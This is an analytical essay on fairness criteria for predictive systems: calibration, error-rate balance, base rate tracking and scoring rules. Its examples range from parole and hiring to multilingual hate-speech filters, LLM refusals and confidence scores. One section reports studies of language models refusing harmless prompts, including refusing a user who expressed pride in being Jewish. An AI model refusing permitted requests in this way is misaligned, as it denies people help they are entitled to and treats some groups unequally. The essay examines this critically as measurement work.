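In the first case, a recommender gives Ann and Bob the probability that they will enjoy each film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. Watching a film they will like with probability *p* is therefore worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so they should watch it if *p* is above 0.5. If all values of *p* are equally common, this rule yields an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Ann's scores are calibrated, so she gets this average.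 If Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, he watches every film with a true probability above 0.3, and his average falls to 0.21. Loi and Heitz say the recommender discriminates against men if it inflates scores for men in general but not for women.

The unfairness would remain even if men and women made the same number of bad choices. If the films that men wrongly choose have a 10% chance of pleasing them, and those that women wrongly choose have a 40% chance, a man loses 0.8 with each mistake and a woman only 0.2.

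In the second case, a judge decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. The label has equal false positive and false negative rates for men and women, but men and women reoffend at different rates, so "high risk" corresponds to a different probability of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count a prisoner as harmed only if kept in prison when he or she would not have reoffended. Among prisoners who would not have reoffended, the same share of men and women are kept in prison, so Loi and Heitz conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the miscalibration is not unfair.

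That conclusion depends on which prisoners one compares. Suppose 50% of men and 20% of women would reoffend if released, and the false positive rate is 20% for both. The judge would wrongly keep 10 of every 100 men in prison but 16 of every 100 women, because more of the women would not have reoffended. Women as a whole are therefore harmed more often, even though the rate of harm is equal among prisoners who would not reoffend.

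Hedden can also reply that the judge case concerns a decision, while calibration applies to the scores behind it. Such a decision can come from applying different thresholds for men and women to calibrated scores. Hedden mentions using different thresholds to address unjust outcomes without changing the predictor, and compares this to a city introducing a congestion charge and cutting taxes for low earners, instead of expecting the charge to solve both traffic and inequality. Beigang separates the two problems in a similar way in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*.

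Loi and Heitz answer that the label is what affects the prisoner. They add that a single threshold can produce the same label if a developer deliberately miscalibrates the scores. Hedden could reply that openly using different thresholds is better than misleading the judge. This is a good answer where courts are free to do this, but Hedden concedes that such thresholds may be too controversial to adopt.

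Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives a harder case in which 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee approves 90% of qualified applicants and rejects 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It therefore approves 162 qualified and 32 unqualified men, and 18 qualified and 48 unqualified women. As a result, 84% of approved men are qualified, compared with 27% of approved women.

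Researchers often test employers for bias by sending them identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass that test, and Lippert-Rasmussen expects many people to agree that the committee is fair. He finds no relevant difference between hiring and sentencing, and concludes that miscalibration need not be unfair in sentencing either, if it results from a difference in base rates.

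To support the verdict on hiring, he supposes the committee gives every man five extra points for being male. More unqualified men would get through, so approvals of men would become less reliable, closer to approvals of women. But as long as a gap remained, anyone who thought calibration necessary would still have to call the process biased against men, which is hard to believe.

Hedden has a good first reply, which is that the committee gives verdicts rather than probabilities, and equal reliability of verdicts is one of the ten criteria that the coin case rules out. The committee would threaten calibration of scores only if it reported probabilities. Suppose it told the employer that each approved applicant had a 69% chance of being qualified, the rate for men and women combined (180 of 260). That figure would be 14 points too low for men and 42 points too high for women.

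The committee would have to take sex into account to correct the miscalibration. Lippert-Rasmussen makes this point against Hedden, since the miscalibrated process here is the one that ignores group membership. Hedden's preference in the unlabelled coins case suggests that he would accept the correction. But a qualified woman could then lose the job because few other women had the chance to qualify, and she would have a serious complaint. Calibrated scores would give the employer more accurate information, but it is much less clear that fairness requires them.

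### Base Rate Tracking as a replacement

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) defends Base Rate Tracking, which ties differences in average score between groups to differences in their base rates. Eva argues that any difference in treatment needs a proportionate difference in behaviour to justify it. On this view, it is unfair to give one group much higher scores than another if the two reoffend about equally often, or to give women the same scores as men if women reoffend much less.

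Base Rate Tracking is most persuasive as a supplement to the weaker form of calibration. Suppose that a score of 0.9 goes with a 60% risk and a score of 0.1 with a 40% risk in both groups, so each score means the same thing in both. If everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in the other scores 0.1, the average scores differ by 0.8 but the base rates differ by only 0.2. Anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will greatly overestimate the difference between the groups. Base Rate Tracking rules out this mismatch, which the weaker form of calibration permits. This matters for COMPAS, which satisfies the weaker form, according to *Reevaluating COMPAS*.

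Hedden can reply that full calibration also rules out the exaggeration, since Stewart and colleagues proved that every fully calibrated score satisfies Base Rate Tracking. But this reply makes it harder to maintain that fairness needs only the weaker form of calibration. Here, breaking the requirement that 0.9 should mean 90% inflates the apparent difference between two groups, so the requirement seems to matter for fairness as well as accuracy.

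Eva also argues that calibration is unnecessary, using a case that Hu reproduces. An algorithm scores drivers' risk by their credit record alone, and the four groups of drivers are equally large:

| | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

A score of 5% is harsher on old drivers, and a score of 10% is harsher on young ones. The two cancel out, because each age group has an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%. Eva therefore considers the algorithm fair to both age groups. Hu is reasonably unconvinced, because an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and lenient scores for other old drivers do little to make up for this. Hedden could make the same reply, since his argument concerns fairness to individuals.

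If the predictor in the coin case swapped the scores in room B, giving 0.4 to the coins labelled 0.6 and 0.6 to those labelled 0.4, the room's average score would still be 0.5. Base Rate Tracking would therefore hold, even though every score in the room favoured the less likely outcome. Eva intends the criterion for use alongside others, and it is a sensible check on averages, but it gives little help to someone who has to interpret a single score.

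### When the groups are tasks or languages

If the groups are kinds of task, the moral part of the argument no longer applies, because a spreadsheet task cannot be treated unfairly. Viganò and colleagues similarly say of their own distinction that it makes no moral difference whether a probability comes from one coin or many when people are only deciding what to do with coins.

The evidential part still applies. Suppose the checker gives a score of 0.7 to 100 English answers, of which 60 are wrong, and to 100 Swahili answers, of which 80 are wrong. A reviewer with time to read 100 answers has no reason to favour either language, and will find about 70 errors by choosing at random. If the scores were 0.6 for the English answers and 0.8 for the Swahili ones, the reviewer would read the Swahili answers and find 80 errors. Bob also loses out by acting on a wrong probability. His being a man matters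 only to the charge of discrimination, and the calculation of his loss would be the same if the recommender were calibrated for comedies but not for thrillers.

Without the moral part, calibration is valuable because it leads to better decisions, so its value depends on what those decisions are. If Bob's scores are wrong but always on the correct side of 0.5, he watches the same films and loses nothing. Loi and Heitz point out that this is unlikely to hold for many users at once. For example, someone who could instead read a book worth 0.5 to them should watch a film only if its probability is above 0.75. A developer who knows which threshold matters can concentrate on calibration near it, but someone evaluating a general-purpose model usually has to check the whole range of scores.

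The form of calibration an evaluator needs also depends on the decision. The weaker form is enough for choosing which answers to review first, as long as higher scores mean higher risk. But the score has to match the actual risk when the evaluator is deciding whether an answer is safe to release without review.

Some objections to calibration are also weaker when the groups are languages or types of task instead of people. A qualified woman may object if a committee marks her down because few other women are qualified, but a correct English answer is not a person who can be treated unfairly. The checker can therefore use the language or the type of task as an input. Alternatively, the developer can leave the scores alone and publish a correction, stating that a score of 0.7 means a 60% chance of being correct in English and an 80% chance in Swahili. Such a correction would be troubling for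 race, and Pleiss and colleagues worry that miscalibrated scores would encourage judges to take race into account. For types of task, the main difficulty is the practical one of measuring the miscalibration and telling users about it.

Unlike tasks, languages have speakers. If the scores are calibrated in English but not in Swahili, people who rely on the Swahili answers are in Bob's position and may make worse decisions because of the group they belong to. Fairness is then another reason for the developer to calibrate the scores in each language, though here it protects the people who use the scores, whereas in the court cases it protects the people being scored.

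## Error-rate balance: should mistakes fall equally on every group?

The case for error-rate balance starts with the people a tool gets wrong, whereas calibration mainly matters to those who rely on its scores. In Broward County, a black defendant who stayed out of trouble was about twice as likely to get a medium or high score as a white defendant who also stayed out of trouble. He could complain that he had done no more wrong than the white defendant, and it would be little comfort to him that a score of 7 means much the same for both races.

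The complaint rests on the principle that people who have done nothing wrong should not face a higher risk of being flagged because of their group. Error-rate balance also covers the opposite mistake, failing to flag real violations. If a filter misses more abuse in one language than in another, the targets of that abuse have a complaint too, and they may be the same people whose harmless messages the filter removes.

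### Four defences

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman looks for a measure that bears on how we treat people. A parole board has to decide how many harmless people to keep in prison to avoid releasing one dangerous person, and it should make that trade in the same way for every group. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives. An example in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* uses a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues:

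| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |

A positive result is about equally reliable for both groups (75% and 76%). But among Greens, the test gives more than three false positives for every sick person it misses, while among Blues, it misses more than four sick people for every false positive. If a parole tool had the same figures, Greens would have good reason to ask why its mistakes tended to count against them.

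Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates. When the checker that flags wrong answers had 20% error rates in both languages, it flagged 100 correct Swahili answers and missed 100 wrong ones, but flagged 160 correct English answers and missed 40 wrong ones. The ratio was 1 in Swahili and 4 in English, even though a correct answer was equally likely to be flagged in either language. Dividing the error rates instead of the counts gives 1 in both. Hellman describes the ratio both ways, so anyone who reports an error ratio should say whether it uses counts or rates.

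A suspicious ratio can point to bad data or to a tool that compounds an earlier injustice. Hellman's example of bad data comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state relied on drunk-driving arrest figures. Justice Brennan doubted them because the police might arrest a reckless young man but escort a reckless young woman home.

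Hellman would prefer to fix the problem by making the tool more accurate, even if it has to use race to decide which other facts to use. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups has to give housing the same weight for everyone. Hellman argues that American law allows more use of race in this way than many developers assume.

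In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes for those groups. They draw on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination by employers and on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we resent people who show us too little goodwill.

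Suppose a judge thinks that wrongly detaining a white defendant is four times as bad as wrongly releasing one, but that the two mistakes are equally bad when the defendant is black. That judge will detain a white defendant only if the risk is above 80%, but a black defendant if it is above 50%. This is clearly unequal care, and it would produce more false positives per false negative among black defendants. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in this ratio between groups as *prima facie* evidence of unfairness. That evidence can mislead, because a judge who cares equally about everyone can still produce different ratios when the groups differ in risk.

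Equal ratios can also hide large differences in accuracy. If two groups have the same base rate, a model with 10% error rates in one and 40% error rates in the other has the same ratio in both, but it serves the second group far worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. Pleiss and colleagues considered making predictions worse for the better-served group, but that would not address this objection.

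Lazar and Stone argue that if a model works badly for a group because of past injustice, people who adopt it anyway help keep that injustice going.

The philosopher David Grant goes further and argues that fairness requires a revised form of equalized odds. One of his concerns, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is "evidentiary unfairness". People from disadvantaged groups often lack the features that predict good outcomes, even when they would repay a loan or stay out of trouble. A reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood may look much the same on paper as a neighbour who will default, while an equally reliable borrower from a rich neighbourhood stands out easily. Even if the lender uses the evidence correctly in both cases, it is more likely to turn down the first borrower.

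### Long's objection

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that the original complaint rests on a mistake about risk. He imagines a course in which every essay deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 A essays and 10 B essays, and Section 2 has 10 A essays and 20 B essays. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 A essays in Section 1 (10%) wrongly get a B, as do 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). Filbert, who wrote one of those 4 essays, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

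Long thinks Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. The lecturer would have graded his essay in the same way there, and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. If the lecturer had been slightly harsher on Section 1, giving 12 Bs of which 75% were right, Filbert should even be glad to be in Section 2, although its false positive rate would still be higher (40% against 15%). From this Long builds a general argument:

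1. A higher false positive rate in a group does not give its members a reason to wish they belonged to another group.
2. If a difference gives them no such reason, they have no complaint of unfair procedure based on it.
3. If no member has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

In this example, the Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but the As are not. In Section 1, 18 of the 20 As are deserved, compared with 6 of the 10 in Section 2. If the lecturer ignored the sections and made mistakes that depended only on what an essay deserved, essays that deserved an A would get one equally often in both sections, apart from chance. So either the lecturer treated the sections differently, which would give Filbert a real complaint, or, as Long's argument requires, the essays that deserved As in Section 2 were harder to tell apart from those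 that deserved Bs.

He also objects to what the criterion recommends. With calibrated scores, equalizing false positive rates generally means using different thresholds for different groups. Suppose a city gives cash to defendants who are likely to be rearrested, to help them stay out of trouble. A false positive is then someone who gets money without needing it. To equalize false positive rates, the city would have to require a higher score for black defendants than for white ones. Equalizing miss rates wouldn't help black defendants either. In Broward County, the tool missed a larger share of rearrested white defendants than of rearrested black ones, so the city would have to make it easier for white defendants to qualify, or harder for black ones.

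Long suggests that error-rate balance seems attractive because we confuse it with a fair lottery. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, but there are only 120 places. A fair lottery gives everyone the same one-in-five chance of missing out. The organizers can do this because they know that all 150 people qualify. A court doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble, so it cannot divide the risk of wrongful detention equally among those who would.

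Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Detaining many harmless people from one community may damage it more than detaining the same number from different places, in which case a court should demand stronger evidence before detaining people from that community. But the justification is the extra harm, and it would hold whatever the group's base rate. Unequal false positive rates can also be a symptom of miscalibration, and Long suspects some in the COMPAS case because of the gap between arrests and crimes.

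### Clear cases and borderline cases

Error rates also depend on how many clear cases a group contains, which statisticians call the problem of infra-marginality. The rates are averages over all the cases in a group, including those far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even if the tool treats borderline cases alike.

Suppose a filter screens 1,000 reported messages from a gardening forum and 1,000 from a politics forum. It removes every message that is more likely than not to be abusive. Its scores are calibrated on both forums and take only three values.

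| | Gardening | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.1, left up | 620 | 500 |
| Score 0.6, removed | 80 | 400 |
| Score 0.9, removed | 300 | 100 |
| Abusive messages | 380 | 380 |
| Harmless messages removed | 62 | 170 |
| Abusive messages left up | 62 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 27% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 13% |

The filter treats messages with the same score the same way on both forums. As in Hedden's coin case, the base rates are also equal, so they cannot explain the gap. The filter removes a larger share of the politics forum's harmless messages because that forum has five times as many borderline messages.

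To lower its false positive rate there to 10%, the filter would have to leave up 270 of the 400 borderline messages. This would spare 108 harmless messages but let through 162 abusive ones, raising the miss rate from 13% to 56%. Raising the false positive rate for gardening messages to match would instead mean removing 120 that score only 0.1, of which 108 are harmless. Neither change would make the filter better at recognizing abuse.

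### How defenders can reply

One reply to Long is that he overlooks a relevant risk by asking only what would have happened to Filbert's actual essay in the other section. A student might know only that she will write an A essay, and not how obvious its merits will be. If past results are a good guide, she should prefer Section 1, where A essays have a 10% chance of getting a B, compared with 40% in the other section. Long considers the chance of a mistake given what the lecturer can see, while ProPublica considers it given what the person will actually do. Both are genuine probabilities, and the dispute is about which one a person can fairly complain about.

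Long has the better answer if fairness means using the available evidence properly, because nobody can act on facts they don't have. Grant accepts that fairness may depend on facts the decision-maker cannot fully know. Wrongful convictions give this view some support. If a court convicts an innocent person on misleading evidence, that person has suffered an injustice even if the jury reasoned well, but it is harder to show that the procedure was unfair to the person's group.

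Grant's revision of equalized odds also changes what counts as a mistake. On the usual definition, a defendant with a 70% risk of reoffending who does not reoffend is a false positive, even though the court was right about the risk. In such cases, Grant would judge the prediction against the risk instead of the outcome. The coin predictor then has error rates of zero in both rooms, since its estimate of every coin's bias is correct. In practice, an evaluator can observe whether someone was rearrested but not their real risk, and so cannot use data like ProPublica's to determine whether a tool meets the revised standard.

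Even with the revision, the criterion still fails in the forum example. A message is already either abusive or harmless when the filter reads it, so removing a harmless message with a score of 0.6 is still a mistake. The same goes for a checker that looks for wrong answers.

A better reply, in the spirit of Lazar and Stone, is to ask why so many messages are borderline. Suppose someone who knows the politics forum well could sort its 400 borderline messages into 250 that are 90% likely to be abusive and 150 that are only 10% likely to be. With that information, the filter would remove 35 harmless messages instead of 170, cutting its false positive rate from 27% to 6%, but it would miss 65 abusive messages instead of 50. The original scores were calibrated, but they didn't reflect a difference between messages that the filter could have learned to detect.

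The gap comes from the mix of cases if even experienced readers of the forum cannot sort those messages. If they can, the gap comes from poor information, and it becomes a wrong when the people responsible could reasonably fix it and don't bother, or when they care less about mistakes that affect one group. This approach seems more useful than treating every gap as unfair or dismissing them all, but it requires evidence that the error rates alone do not provide.

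### Content filters in eleven languages

Some of that evidence comes from *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026), which tested five openly available filters on public test messages that native speakers had written or checked. Each language had about 900 harmless messages that resembled hate speech, such as those quoting it to condemn it, and about 140 hateful messages without slurs or swearing. The filters were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen for unsafe content. The guard models were tested on at least 418 of the harmless messages in each language. The table gives results for four of the filters.

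| Harmless flagged / hateful missed | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| French | 21% / 74% | 42% / 54% | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% |
| Portuguese | 29% / 75% | 58% / 25% | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

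The classifier flags any message that scores at least 0.5, whatever its language. But its typical score for a harmless message was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so it missed more than half of the hateful French messages and flagged more than half of the harmless Portuguese ones. Across the eleven languages, languages with more false positives tended to have fewer misses (a correlation of −0.73). French speakers got too little protection and Portuguese speakers were flagged too often largely because of where each language's scores fell relative to 0.5.

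Setting a separate threshold for each language would mostly exchange wrongly flagged harmless messages for missed hateful ones, or the reverse. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64, so it could barely tell harmless messages from hateful ones in any language. Even a useless filter that flagged half of all messages at random would satisfy error-rate balance perfectly, because its error rates would be 50% in every language.

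The word list flagged no harmless Hindi messages but also missed every hateful one, because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the Hindi test messages are in Latin letters. Anyone who compared only false positives would wrongly conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best.

Native speakers' judgments help to show whether a filter's errors come from poor information or from hard cases. Sabadin and colleagues measured annotators by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful messages and the share of harmless messages that a person labels correctly. Individual annotators reached 0.86 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard both had an AUROC of only 0.59. The two measures are equal for a yes-or-no judgment, and comparing them otherwise generally favours the filters. People who knew Arabic could clearly read the messages, so the filters failed because they had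 poor information. In French, annotators reached only 0.70 and labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless messages hateful. The two guard models did at least as well, at about 0.80, so many of the French errors may come from messages whose correct label is open to dispute.

More capable models did not close the gap. In nine of the languages, AUROC averaged 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. If the developers could collect better Arabic and Hindi examples without making the other languages worse, Lazar and Stone would have a strong case for calling the remaining gap unfair, at least where the speakers are disadvantaged. The study does not establish how much such data would help, and PolyGuard's 17 training languages already included Arabic and Hindi.

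These results call for caution for several reasons. The researchers tested all three guard models on moderating hate speech, but the developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. The classifier's listed training languages do not include Portuguese. The test messages are deliberately difficult, so users would not see these error rates in ordinary conversation. The messages are also not translations of one another, so some languages may have had harder ones. The researchers have a commercial interest in the question because all three work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour, although they did not test its products.

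Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and they tested it on 100 messages per language, the best and worst results would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. The actual gap in the classifier's false positive rates was 23 points, compared with 10 expected by chance. PolyGuard's was 12 points, compared with 13 expected. PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, but that is weak evidence that it is more prone to false positives in Arabic. The evidence that it misses more hate in Arabic is stronger.

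Measured error rates are also only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. Sabadin and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap's team, which found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. Annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. A filter trained and tested on the original labels could have equal measured error rates and still wrongly silence speakers of that dialect, because the test would count many of its mistakes as correct.

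### Refusals in 21 language models

A similar problem arises when chatbots refuse requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studied over 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public) to English prompts from four benchmarks. Other language models labeled each response a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Refusing a harmless prompt is a false positive, and giving an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt is a miss. A safe answer to a harmful prompt, such as one that corrects its premise, is not a miss.

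On the OR-Bench benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 30% of harmful ones. Across models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), though they would have moved in opposite directions if models differed only in how cautious they were. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both errors below 1%, while Airavata, a model developed for Indian languages, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones. A developer therefore cannot justify a high refusal rate just by saying that safety requires it.

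The groups here are the people mentioned in the prompts, who may not be the people typing them. Comparing refusal rates between groups can be misleading if prompts about one group are more often harmful. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If 20% of the prompts about one group are harmful and 60% of those about another are, the model will refuse 22% of the first set and 56% of the second. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's refusal rate as if all the groups had the same proportion of harmful prompts. With 40% harmful prompts, both groups would have a rate of 39%. In the real data, the correction was as large as 1.2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European model.

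This removes one effect of the mix of cases, but not infra-marginality. Two groups can have the same share of harmful prompts while one has many more prompts that are hard to classify. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 12% of those about Latino people, compared with 9% of all harmless prompts on the same benchmark. Some of that gap could come from borderline wording. Other refusals are harder to excuse. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish, which no competent reader would consider borderline. The model most likely reacted to a word it associated with abuse. Error-rate balance is meant to capture this kind of complaint.

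Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people. For example, Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of harmful prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate on that benchmark. The researchers suspect that safety training includes too few examples about disability. If so, the problem is a lack of information, which developers could address. But DeepSeek-R1-7B did not fit the pattern. It did worst on prompts about Jewish people, giving unsafe answers to 0.6% of them.

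Differences this small are hard to interpret because the judges disagreed about which answers were unsafe. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers on that benchmark at 0.1%, and the other put it at 1.1%. This gap is larger than any between the first judge's rates by group, which ranged from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for prompts about women. The two judges agreed closely about refusals, so the evidence that Llama-3.1-8B refuses more harmless prompts about some groups is much stronger.

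### Models that err in opposite directions

*Safety-Flag* (Yibo Hu, 2026) tested how well language models, acting as moderators, flag unsafe content and let the rest pass. The benchmark combines about 200 items from each of seven existing safety tests, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items in each. Differences in base rates therefore cannot explain why a model makes more mistakes on one test than on another. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, but OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones.

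These figures show which mistakes a model tends to make, but not whether those mistakes fall evenly across social groups or dialects, because the benchmark does not report results for each one. Some of the imbalance also comes from the form of the question. The models had to choose between option A, to flag, and option B, not to flag. In a smaller test of four models on three of the benchmarks, Hu swapped the letters, and the direction of error reversed in 4 of the 12 combinations, all involving OLMo-2-7B or Gemma-2-9B. Because a preference for one letter can affect the error ratio, the ratio alone does not show that the developers cared more about one mistake than the other.

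Hu also tested four guard models, leaving out one of the seven benchmarks because they weren't built to judge its questions about everyday morality. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two missed a great deal of harmful content. ShieldGemma missed 50%, mainly because the tests included harms that its policy doesn't cover. The policy covers only four kinds of harm, and ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with fourteen categories. If a platform relied on ShieldGemma to catch the other kinds of harm, the victims of those harms would still be unprotected, and that would be the platform's fault.

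A model's error rate in one job is a poor guide to its error rate in another. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them. Hu found that the same model, acting as a moderator, flagged an average of 85% of harmless items across seven sources, including XSTest. A developer who wants to know whether a model's mistakes fall evenly on different groups has to measure them in the job the model will do.

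## Accuracy and ranking: why a calibrated model can still be useless

A model that gives every case its group's base rate as a score is calibrated, and one that flags cases at random has equal error rates, but neither separates positive cases from negative ones within a group.

Suppose three forecasters each predict the same 1,000 cases, 500 of which turn out positive. The constant forecaster always says 0.5. The bold forecaster says 0.9 for 500 cases, of which 450 turn out positive, and 0.1 for the other 500, of which 50 do. The timid forecaster says 0.6 for every case that turns out positive and 0.4 for every case that doesn't.

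| | Constant | Bold | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The constant and bold forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the bold one helps people decide which cases to act on. The timid forecaster has the worst calibration but ranks cases best. Accuracy depends on the threshold. At 0.7, the timid forecaster flags nothing and is right only half the time, while the bold one is still right 90% of the time.

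### Proper scoring rules and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score puts the bold forecaster first because it takes the stated numbers at face value. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. If a forecaster believes that a case is positive with probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

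which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper rule. Someone who believes 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but only 0.3 from reporting 1, so it pays to exaggerate.

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. Group the cases by score, and let *w* be the share of cases with score *s*, *o* the share of those that turn out positive, and *p* the overall base rate. Then

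Brier score = Σ *w*(*s* − *o*)² − Σ *w*(*o* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term, *reliability*, is the calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. The second, *resolution*, measures how far the scores separate cases into groups with different outcome frequencies, so higher is better. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on the base rate.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
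|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bold | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Timid | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Anyone who knows the timid forecaster's record can read 0.6 as 1 and 0.4 as 0, which reduces the Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't do this for the constant forecaster, because it only replaces one constant with another. Poor calibration is therefore often easy to fix, but improving resolution requires better information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from Murphy's result that a useful confidence signal needs both calibration and resolution.

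The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare across data sets. If only 10% of cases are positive, a forecaster who always says 0.1 scores 0.09, the same as the bold forecaster above. A lower Brier score also doesn't always mean better calibration, although *ConfidenceBench* (2026) describes it that way. On that benchmark's four-choice questions, a random guesser who always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 80% scores 0.07, even though its confidence is 15 points too low.

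### Well-calibrated scores that automate nothing

Language models' confidence scores show the same split. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares ways of deciding which of a model's answers can be released without human review. The model, a small one with 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 questions and got 81% right. A correct answer counts as the positive case. The last column of the table gives the share of answers each method could release while keeping 95% of the released answers correct.

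| | Expected calibration error | Resolution | AUROC | Released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya, a model built for yes-or-no judgments | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| The same model judging its answer in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
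| Confidence the model states with its answer | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The probe is a simple classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. It had the worst calibration in this table but was by far the most useful. The stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed near the overall accuracy. It took only eight distinct values, so it offered few possible thresholds.

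Rescaling the probe's scores without changing their order cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. After the same rescaling, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.15. Before rescaling, the probe's Brier score was no better than that of always forecasting the base rate, so anyone judging it only by a proper scoring rule would have missed its value.

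AUROC also doesn't show how many answers a predictor can release at a strict target. Two other predictors, which used only the text of the questions and answers, both had an AUROC of 0.80, but one could release 22.7% of answers at the 95% target and the other only 9.0%. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, whereas a strict target depends on the few answers at the top.

These results come from one small model, and about 98% of the questions came from a single reading-comprehension data set. A larger model might judge answers much better. On six other data sets, the probe could release only 20.7% of answers at the same target, even with a newly chosen threshold, but no other method could release more than 0.4%.

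### Seidenfeld's case against calibration

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, Seidenfeld (1985) argued that calibration cannot show that one set of forecasts is more reliable than another, in either the short run or the long run.

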